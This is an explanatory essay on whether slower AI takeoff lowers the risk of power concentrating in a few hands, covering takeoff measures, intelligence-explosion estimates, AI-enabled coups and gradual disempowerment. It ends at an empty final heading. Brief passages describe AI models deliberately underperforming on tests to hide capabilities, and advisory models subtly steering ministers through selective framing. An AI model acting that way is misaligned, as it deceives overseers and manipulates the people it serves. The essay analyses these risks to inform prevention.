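# Does slower AI progress lower the risk of concentrated power, or only change how it happens?

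## Takeoff speed and the routes to concentrated power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could put power over the world's future into the hands of very few people. Researchers who take this risk seriously describe two main ways this could happen. A company or government could suddenly pull so far ahead of everyone else in AI that it can take control. Or, over years, machines could replace the workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed, leaving most people without the means to make anyone listen to them.

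Which of the two is more likely depends partly on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff gives people time to react, but it also gives the second process time to finish. Writers on the subject use the terms in different ways, so the terms need to be clarified before anyone can say whether slower progress would make the world safer from concentrated power.

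### What counts as extreme power concentration

*Extreme power concentration* (2025), written by Rose Hadshar for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is one of the few general introductions to the subject. Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, is concerned about a future in which a small group of humans makes all the important decisions and nobody else can effectively check them.

Today's inequality is severe but falls well short of that. Hadshar counts over 800 million people living on less than $3 a day and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections, while the three richest men together own around $1 trillion. Yet more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in only about 0.6% of it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Hadshar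 said that if AI stayed at its present level permanently, the worry would be moderate concentration, within the historical range.

Seizing a single government would not meet the definition, because no institution today, however powerful, makes all the important decisions. The definition could be met even if people lived comfortably on state handouts and kept voting, as long as a few others made those decisions. It is vague about how small the group must be. In a forum post announcing the profile, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* (2025), Hadshar reports that some researchers worry mostly about one ruler or a handful, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. The executives of several competing companies could qualify as a group.

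Hadshar also sets aside the case in which AI systems take power for themselves, either deliberately or because humans gradually hand everything over to them. This boundary is a matter of convenience, since many scenarios would involve both AI systems and a few humans gaining power, and the forces that could disempower all humans could equally disempower all but a few. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that researchers who study the gradual loss of human control find the line arbitrary, and largely agreed with them. Still, the boundary keeps the focus on which humans end up in charge.

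### How fast is fast?

Takeoff speed is distinct from timelines, which concern when AI will reach a given level. AI might reach human level in 2028 and take ten more years to far surpass people, or reach it in 2045 and take six months. But the two are linked. In the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson points out that for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come first have done less to speed up research. Comparing a fast takeoff with a slow one therefore often means comparing different arrival dates as well.

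Progress can also be smooth without being slow. In the older debate, "slow takeoff" often meant only a curve without a sudden jump. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than its neighbour but the slope is still steep. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but when the same growth rate later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year, society is transformed.

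Most people who expect a fast takeoff expect an intelligence explosion to drive it. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any human at such work could design a still better machine, and so on. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use the term for very rapid AI progress that comes from this feedback, and deliberately set no threshold for how rapid. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, better software and chip designs are not enough to speed up AI progress, which accelerates only once robots also build more chip factories. Such an explosion would start at about the pace of 2020–2024 and become extremely fast later.

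The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the early debate its clock. As Katja Grace summarises his book *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom counted from the first human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A simple equation lay behind this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

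Bostrom modeled a system's rate of improvement as optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power grows along with the AI. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance grows just as quickly. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely.

Davidson and colleagues now consider the fast version very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new leading model takes about three months. The takeoff model they cite gives a transition of months even under very aggressive assumptions. They add that language models had arguably reached human level by early 2025, by the standards of the earlier discussion, but superintelligence had not followed within days.

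Davidson's own measure, from 2023, asks how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The percentages depend on pay. Each task has a weight:

weight of a task = money people earn doing that task / money people earn doing all tasks

Each task is weighted by the share of pay people earned doing it in 2020, so if they earned one dollar in fifty while writing emails, emails would count for 2%. The weights stay fixed so that the measure does not change as AI takes over work. AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations could make the change within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough chips to run the copies of the AI needed to replace everyone who does the task.

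Davidson's best guess was that this transition would take about three years. That figure isn't comparable to Bostrom's minutes and days, because Davidson's period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson guessed that the later stretch, from human-level AI to superintelligence, would take between one and twelve months. These forecasts predate most of today's AI systems, and Davidson acknowledges that nobody can observe the percentages directly. Alexander was already unsure in 2023 whether AI had passed the 20% mark.

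### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI systems' abilities improve, from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI changes the world outside the laboratory. A measure of what AI *could* automate tracks capabilities takeoff, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has put the systems to work.

Impact is usually measured by economic output. Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected a comparatively slow takeoff, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson generalises this by comparing successive doubling times. If output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. By this test, even the Industrial Revolution was not fast, because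 the ratios between 1100 and 1913 were all between 2 and 3. A simpler measure in the same report is how long yearly growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

AI's capabilities can grow much faster than its effects on society. Regulators may forbid the use of advanced systems, or firms may distrust them, and these barriers could last for decades. Physical limits also restrict AI's impact. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labor would raise output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stayed the same. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* discusses the extreme case, a "silent" intelligence explosion, in which AI changes society little until extremely advanced agents exist. Forethought doubts that this case deserves most of the attention, partly because today's systems already seem close to kinds that could cause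 important changes.

AI's effects could also spread faster than its abilities improve, if organisations adopt each generation more quickly than the last. The pace of adoption may differ from one part of society to another. An army under pressure from a rival might automate in a few years, while hospitals and courts might take thirty.

### Two routes, and some mixtures

A sudden seizure of power is possible when one actor has a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to overpower all others. The literature usually calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

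A country can also gain a decisive lead without any small group within it gaining one. In a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States might have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs if it had used them without restraint. Another doubted it, given what the Soviet Union had already survived. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 7*, thought the suggestion plausible but said that any small group involved would have struggled to do the same. Using the bombs still required many Americans to cooperate. Much of the worry about AI is that it might offer a similar advantage without requiring the cooperation of so many people.

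In the seizure route, an actor uses a decisive lead to take control. For example, a company might secretly automate its own research in March and have systems years ahead of any rival's by September. It could then use them to break into the military networks of the major powers, disable whatever could threaten it, and dictate terms, leaving five people in control of the world with no one able to stop them.

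In the gradual route, control passes to a few people over years through automation, wealth, dependence and influence, and nobody ever holds a decisive lead. For example, a dozen firms might sell AI systems of about equal quality for fifteen years. During that time, employers let their staff go one department at a time, governments come to draw most of their revenue from the AI firms, and ministers take advice from the firms' products. Elections continue, but a general strike would no longer stop anything because hardly anyone works. Eventually the government discovers that it cannot refuse what the firms' owners want, and it would be hard to say when it lost that ability.

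Real events may well mix the two routes. In the fictional scenario that Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, an intelligence explosion in 2029 gives one company an early lead, which it uses to gain seats on a government council. Its executives then spend years steering the council through the AI systems that draft its proposals and filter its information. By 2035 they could seize control outright, but they don't need to. Other cases don't fit neatly into either route. A head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey him personally and then cancel the next election. That is a sudden seizure, but as Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, it could happen with many evenly matched AI companies and no large intelligence explosion.

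The routes also respond to different kinds of speed. A seizure of the first kind depends mainly on AI capability, and on one actor having it before the others. The gradual route depends on impact, because even a very capable system doesn't reduce people's leverage if no employer or ministry uses it. So if AI abilities advanced quickly while regulation held back their use, progress would look slow in the economic statistics, but a seizure could still happen.

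If takeoff is slow in both senses, Hadshar said in the same interview, some dangers would largely disappear, such as a company secretly building a robot army within months. Others would play a larger role, including economic dangers and the slow erosion of people's ability to understand what is going on. The effect on total risk depends on how these changes compare in size. Total risk would fall if the danger from the gradual route stayed the same. If that danger grew by as much as the danger of seizure shrank, the world would be just as likely to end up under the control of a few, though it would take longer.

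## The view that a fast takeoff is the main danger

The usual case for slower progress starts from the risk that a small group seizes power, because a decisive lead is easier to gain when AI improves quickly. If most of the risk comes from such seizures, slowing AI down makes the world safer. Few writers state this conclusion so bluntly, but several have worked out the steps, most notably Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that if a company automates its own research, a handful of people could gain power that nobody outside can inspect or resist.

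### How one project could pull ahead

The automation of AI research is well under way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI systems wrote a few percent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan, Winter and colleagues think policymakers should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years.

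Full automation would enlarge the research workforce enormously. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, the chips that one company already has could run the equivalent of millions. Those AI researchers would design better successors, which would do still more research. But easy discoveries tend to come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Forecasters express the balance between these two forces as a single number:

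r = doublings of software performance / doublings of total research effort

Suppose r is 1.5. Doubling all the research done so far makes the software about 2.8 times better. If better software means proportionally more research labor, the workforce also becomes about 2.8 times larger. The next doubling needs twice as much work but takes only about 71% as long, and the one after that is faster still. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before, and progress would gradually slow.

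Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

A shortage of chips might well get in the way. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether they must. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The futurist Ramez Naam is among those who still doubt it, as Naam (2026) explains in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

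### Three years of progress in four months

The balance of power depends on how much the leader gains before anyone catches up. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, cites an estimate from a then-unpublished paper by Davidson that gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone brings as much progress as three years at recent rates. That is roughly the difference between GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, and ChatGPT. A company with a four-month lead could therefore be that far ahead by the time its nearest rival automated its own research.

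The 40% estimate is conditional on full automation, so it is not the chance that such a jump will ever happen. It counts only progress after that point, though AI will already have sped up research before then, probably for the leader's rivals as well. It also covers only software, so buying more chips, or using more of them for AI development, would add to the gain.

"Recent rates" is a demanding standard, because recent progress has come from more chips as well as better software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues combine both in a measure called effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase. Fitting that into four months would require effective compute to double about every 12 days, nine times as fast as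 before.

The 40% is best read as an informed guess. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2 for r, but its range runs from 0.4, at which progress would fade, to 3.6, at which it would accelerate sharply. Davidson and Houlden also had to guess how far software could improve before reaching its limits, and they relied largely on interviews. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that the uncertainty about those limits was much wider than the model allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

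Even if the jump happened, a three-year lead might not be decisive. The rival might steal the leader's software, or the leader might need time to turn clever AI into weapons. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

### From a leading project to a few people

A company can have a large lead without giving a small group unchecked power. The rest of the argument concerns what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call exclusive access, which is when a few people have AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. The gap matters more than the ability itself, because if everyone had such systems, different groups could still keep each other in check.

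Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink. An intelligence explosion could leave the leader's rivals behind. Rising costs could also drive companies out, and a government might merge projects for security, but neither of these requires a fast takeoff. However, more than twenty groups have trained models near the top of the cost range since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Davidson and colleagues mention this but think the reasons to expect fewer projects are stronger.

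Speed matters more for the groups behind the leaders. The cost of developing a leading model has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to match a given level of performance has been falling by about two-thirds a year. Poorer groups can therefore often reproduce the leaders' results one to two years later. That delay might be tolerable in a slow takeoff. In the explosion that the 40% estimate describes, the leader would gain three years' worth of progress in the first four months.

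Companies also hold back their best systems, at least for a while. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. If progress were nine times faster, a three-month delay would leave the public behind by more than two years of progress at today's pace. A company might never release its most dangerous systems, such as those that can design weapons.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use. But of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what companies would do, only half expected them to keep such systems internal. A fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the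 company or on what governments did.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that releasing a system that speeds up research would help competitors. Many interviewees also pointed out that chips are scarce. One suggested that $100,000 worth of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would be foolish to rent it out. Those who expected release mostly thought that companies would need the revenue. One of them, a startup founder, pointed out that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that sales are growing. The sample isn't representative, since most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, but companies do face commercial pressure both to release such systems and to keep them secret.

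Access could narrow inside the company too. Today many employees use the strongest models, often with few safety restrictions, because they need them for their work. Once AI does the research, employees will no longer need that access. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted access, perhaps citing productivity, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security. AI systems loyal to one leader would make it even easier for that leader to exclude everyone else.

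Outsiders might not notice. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what to report. The few people in control could instruct a model to do badly on tests. If one project were far ahead, no independent auditor would have the technical skill to check its systems, and the government might depend on that project for its own AI. There would also be little time to act. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that human institutions would have to make decisions much faster than they are designed to.

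The few people with access could then try to take over a country. They might have their AI design autonomous weapons without employing any engineers who could blow the whistle, or hack military robots the state had already deployed. They would not need to defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Exclusive access could be dangerous even if hardly any ministry or army unit used advanced AI, because the plotters could develop the means of attack themselves. This route therefore depends more on capability takeoff than on impact takeoff.

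Seizing one country falls short of the extreme concentration that Hadshar describes, unless that country dominates the rest. Katzke and Futerman (2024) connect the two in *The Manhattan Trap*, which examines the argument that the United States should race China to superintelligence because the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They reply that if this is right, the few people in control of the system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

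They also explain why such an advantage would probably have to come from a sudden leap. If AI improved gradually, rival states would see the threat coming and could use espionage, sabotage or force to stop it. The technology would also spread across borders before anyone could get far ahead. The leader would also have to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, or those rivals could still deter it. Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage in order to criticise the case for racing, and do not argue that superintelligence would provide one.

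### Three kinds of explosion, and who would control them

Not every intelligence explosion would favor a single company. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues distinguish them by what AI has to improve before progress accelerates. Better software may be enough. If it isn't, AI may also have to design better chips, which takes longer, and if that isn't enough either, AI and robots may have to build more chip factories, which takes longer still.

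| | Software | AI-technology | Full-stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI improves | Software | Software and chip technology | Software, chip technology and chip production |
| Longest delay | About three months to train a new model | Many months to print new chips | Years to build factories |
| Chance that progress accelerates | About 50% | About 75% | About 90% |
| Who controls it | Owners of existing chips and algorithms | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | Those owners, the chip supply chain and much of heavy industry |
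| Countries likely to be involved | United States | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Also China, the Gulf states and many others |
| Distribution of power | Potentially very concentrated | More widely spread | Widely spread |

The odds are rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, which would lower all of them. They also overlap, because if software alone can drive acceleration, adding better chips will not prevent it. So the figures imply about a 50% chance that software is enough, a 25% chance that chip technology is needed as well, a 15% chance that more factories are needed too, and a 10% chance that progress doesn't accelerate at all. Of these outcomes, an explosion driven by software alone concentrates power most.

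In a software explosion, the leader needs only the chips and algorithms it already has, so few outsiders can veto its plans. In an AI-technology explosion, it also needs chipmakers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, and the firms that supply their machines, such as ASML in the Netherlands. These firms and their governments could refuse to cooperate or demand something in return. Doubling the number of chips might take about a year, judging by how quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled. A full-stack explosion would also involve mines, construction firms and power stations, and rivals would have years to respond.

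This is probably the best argument that slower progress spreads power, because it identifies people with something to withhold. But their leverage may not last. A large software explosion could come first and then shorten the delays in making chips and building factories. One company might then begin the industrial stage with a huge lead, and its suppliers would be bargaining with a company that could soon replace them.

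Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also warn that a full-stack explosion may favor authoritarian states. China and Saudi Arabia might expand their industry faster because they regulate it less, and authoritarian governments may be able to keep savings high and invest more. Power could then be spread over many countries but held by very few people within the fastest-growing ones. Counting powerful states would miss this, because a world with a dozen powerful dictatorships would seem less concentrated than a world with one, even though most people would have no say in either.

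### Slow takeoff and the existing balance of power

In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014), written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord compared a fast takeoff lasting months, weeks or days with a slow one lasting years or decades. They thought that in a slow takeoff, companies would probably license their AI to others and competitors would have time to catch up. In the short term, they thought, this would preserve "something closer to the existing balance of power".

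That was only one of their reasons for preferring a slow takeoff. They also expected it to help with safety, because researchers would understand the systems better and far more people would work on the problem once the danger was obvious. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were not sure that having many powerful actors would be better overall, and they recommended pushing towards slow takeoff mainly because it would allow more safety work.

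People who favor slow takeoff for safety reasons may prefer fewer actors. OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that the safest path combined an early arrival of human-level AI with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an online post by two outsiders who tried to reconstruct the reasoning, lists having more actors involved as a drawback of slow takeoff. An early start would partly offset this, because a few Western companies would still be ahead and might be able to coordinate. But a few companies that can agree on safety rules can also agree on other things, so showing that slow takeoff lowers the risk of accidents does not automatically show that it lowers the risk of concentrated power.

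The same post explains why slowing AI down now might not produce a slow takeoff. If developers paused while chips kept improving and piling up, they could later make a sudden jump by using all that computing power at once. One commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of a takeoff depends mostly on the technology.

### What slow worlds would have to be like

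Even if a fast takeoff is as dangerous as this argument suggests, a slow one may not be safer, partly because someone might still gain a decisive lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical examples to argue that someone could. He withdrew the original argument in a later review, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had come to think that a project producing only a small part of the world's progress would find it extremely hard to stay three years ahead throughout a slow takeoff. But he was still puzzled that rapid takeovers have been common in history and that power has become more concentrated over time.

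The actors who remain in the race must also be willing and able to check one another. Several companies with equally good AI could stop any one of them from conquering the rest and still do nothing for the public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a single leading project would make a coup much more likely, but they don't think having several evenly matched projects would rule one out. They also mention, without judging how plausible it is, that a company with a lasting monopoly might outgrow the state. By reinvesting trillions of dollars in earnings, it could grow faster than the rest of the economy and eventually own most of the country's resources, perhaps without breaking a law.

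The extra time also has to help the people trying to prevent a takeover. A slow takeoff could give them the years they may need to build laws, audits and institutions that could stop one. But it would also give governments time to automate their own work, which Chan and colleagues warn could eventually reduce the number of people whose support someone would need to seize power. Citizens might then lack the leverage to enforce the rules they had written in the meantime, even if those rules were good.

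A longer dangerous period also has to carry less risk each year, or the total risk will not fall. To take invented numbers, a 10% risk every year for two years adds up to 19%, about the same as the 18% total from a 1% risk every year for twenty years.

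## The view that power can concentrate without a fast takeoff

A decisive lead matters because it lets one actor overpower its rivals. But most people have never been strong enough to rival a government or a large company. They have influence because governments and companies need their work, taxes and obedience, all of which people can withhold. If AI made those contributions unnecessary, people would lose that influence even if a dozen evenly matched companies sold the AI and no country was ahead of the others.

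Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They accept that people steer economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that economies and governments have always needed human labor and thought, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an Oxford economics paper, Carvalho (2025) examines a similar outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very bad.

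### From wages to capital

Machines have taken over particular kinds of work for centuries, and wages have risen anyway. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the standard explanation that tools and workers need each other. Someone with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. As owners buy more tools, each tool earns them less, while workers become scarce relative to tools and can ask for higher pay.

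capital's share of income = (value of capital × yearly return) / total income

To take invented numbers, suppose owners have $100 worth of machines that return 5% a year, or $5. They then double the number of machines. If the machines need workers to run them, the return might fall to 2%, and the owners would earn only $4. If the machines can run themselves, the return might fall only to 4.5%, and the owners would earn $9.

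In developed countries, capital's share of income has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100% once AI and robots can do all the work. They also point out that if some important goods still required human labor, demand for that labor could rise sharply and workers' share could increase. So this part of the argument depends on nearly complete automation of both physical and office work.

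The shift would matter for power because capital is distributed much less equally than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and automation would add little to the value of an ordinary house in Kansas City.

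Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push the Gini coefficient for income to around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, the rich tend to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns, partly because small investors can't buy into private companies. After fifty years, a fortune that grows by 7% a year is about 2.6 times as large as one that started equal and grew by 5%.

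US workers' share of income is already at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The Commerce Department instead measures pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which fell to 49.6% in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). By that measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

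Most of the decline in labor's share of national income came too early for modern AI to explain it. The chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows labor's share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so for most of that period workers had already lost roughly 7 to 10 of the 11 points lost since 2000. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record their income.

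Evidence from the job market is mixed too. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, though it might be replacing some younger and less experienced ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). US employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced between January and October 2026, more than twice the number for all of 2025, but for only 1,265 in October. These figures come from a Taiwanese news report (方, *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*, 2026) and reflect the reasons employers gave, which may not be the real ones.

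Labor's share of income is also an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. Power station operators earn a tiny part of national income but could black out a city by going on strike. Workers as a whole might therefore keep a lot of influence even if their share of income became small, as long as machines couldn't replace those who remained. Conversely, someone whose employer keeps them on out of kindness may draw a full salary but have no leverage.

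### States that no longer need taxpayers

People who lost their wages could still ask the state for help, but *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that the state would have less reason to give it. In the paper's account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten those in power through elections or revolt. A government funded by taxes on productive citizens benefits from good schools, roads and courts. If its money came from AI companies instead, it would no longer have a financial reason to educate children.

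Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, and Norway about 30%. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when ordinary countries' budgets begin to look like those of oil states. The sources of government revenue would test their argument more directly than labor's share of income, because they show whom the government depends on.

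Oil states don't all treat their people badly. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference largely by the threats each ruler faced. In their account, Oman's sultan had reason to fear a revolt, so he bought support with public services. He stayed in power while his people's health improved.

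Norway has oil wealth, a strong democracy and a national investment fund worth over $300,000 per person. But it had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's established democracies, though Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the effect of oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries.

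The comparison with oil is weakened by the fact that AI companies compete, whereas an oilfield belongs to whoever controls the land. Competition could push AI prices so low that the companies have little profit to tax. Barr also described this possibility, in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and small businesses thrive on it. But cheap AI would not by itself make workers necessary again, because the profits might go to chipmakers, landowners or the companies that use AI, and a government could tax those profits instead of wages.

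### Soldiers and officials who could refuse

A government that no longer needs its citizens' money still has to keep them under control, and until now governments have needed other citizens to do that. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this limits rulers. A government that mistreats the people from whom it recruits its police and soldiers risks being overthrown by them, or having them stand aside while someone else overthrows it. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order, for instance to fire on a crowd.

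Officials have a less visible form of the same power, because they decide how strictly to apply a rule, which cases to pursue and how quickly to act. Even dictatorships need people to staff their security services, and those people may have convictions of their own or relatives among protesters. AI systems would have neither if they were reliably under control. They could also watch far more people than human agents can, which might allow a government to stop a protest before it began. A government that could do this would no longer be restrained by the fear of revolt that helped the people of Oman.

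Power can concentrate within countries even if none of them has a decisive lead over the others. Two hostile states could buy equally good drones and surveillance systems, and each could use them against its own population. The two governments would still check each other, but neither would have to answer to its own people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that competition between the states might even speed up this concentration, because a country that kept humans in its army and ministries could fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

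This part of the argument rests more on history than on recent data. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they depended on citizens for taxes, labor and military service. If Tilly was right, replacing those citizens with machines removes one cause of representative government. Representative government could still survive, because institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. How much power concentrates would also depend on whom the machines obey. An automated army that answered only to a president would concentrate power much more than one that also needed the approval of a legislature or a court.

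### Advice from a few companies

Even a government that kept its human soldiers might come to depend on AI to make decisions. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens who want to challenge a decision find it too complicated to understand without AI, and an official who reviews it needs still more AI. Elections continue, but neither voters nor politicians can judge the choices they face.

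Whoever controls the systems could then influence decisions without giving any orders. Suppose three companies supplied the models that most of the world's ministries used. Without stating anything false, the models could consistently list one option first, or describe the risks of regulating AI in more detail than the risks of leaving it unregulated. Each minister would receive advice that looked sound, and nobody would see the pattern without comparing thousands of answers. This is roughly how the executives in Hadshar's fictional scenario come to steer a government council.

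The public could become dependent in the same way, as AI systems write more of what people read and become their tutors, therapists and friends. A June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters in conversation. This shows that AI can change minds, but the experiment tested open argument, so it can't show whether a company could steer its users for years without anyone noticing. Rival companies would have a strong incentive to expose such steering, and people could ask several systems the same question. So dependence is much more dangerous if only a few companies supply the advice and they share interests, such as avoiding regulation or taxes.

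### How the losses could reinforce one another

Societies have ways of correcting such problems. A government can regulate companies, voters can replace the government, and a change in public opinion can influence both. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this influence runs in both directions. The tobacco industry, for example, spent money for decades to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising in favor of further automation, which would earn them more money to spend on influence.

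A remedy can also shift power to the state. If automation ends most people's wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People then depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer needs to tax their wages for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this gives the state economic leverage over its citizens. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI carries a similar risk, because it gives officials more control over what people read and hear.

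No one has to plan any of this. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors do, an army automates because its enemy has, and a lonely person talks to an AI companion because it is always available. Kulveit and colleagues think those who don't adopt AI will tend to fall behind those who do.

Feedback can also keep a good situation stable. In an online exchange with some of the paper's authors, Tom Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state, which start out good, would not reinforce one another to stay that way. The best answer in the paper is that all three have depended on human labor and thought, which AI could replace everywhere at about the same time. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes things worse. He expects automation to provoke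 conflict and organised opposition, which could slow the process, reverse it or change its course unexpectedly. This makes a steady decline less likely, though the opposition might lose or act too late.

### Who would be left in charge

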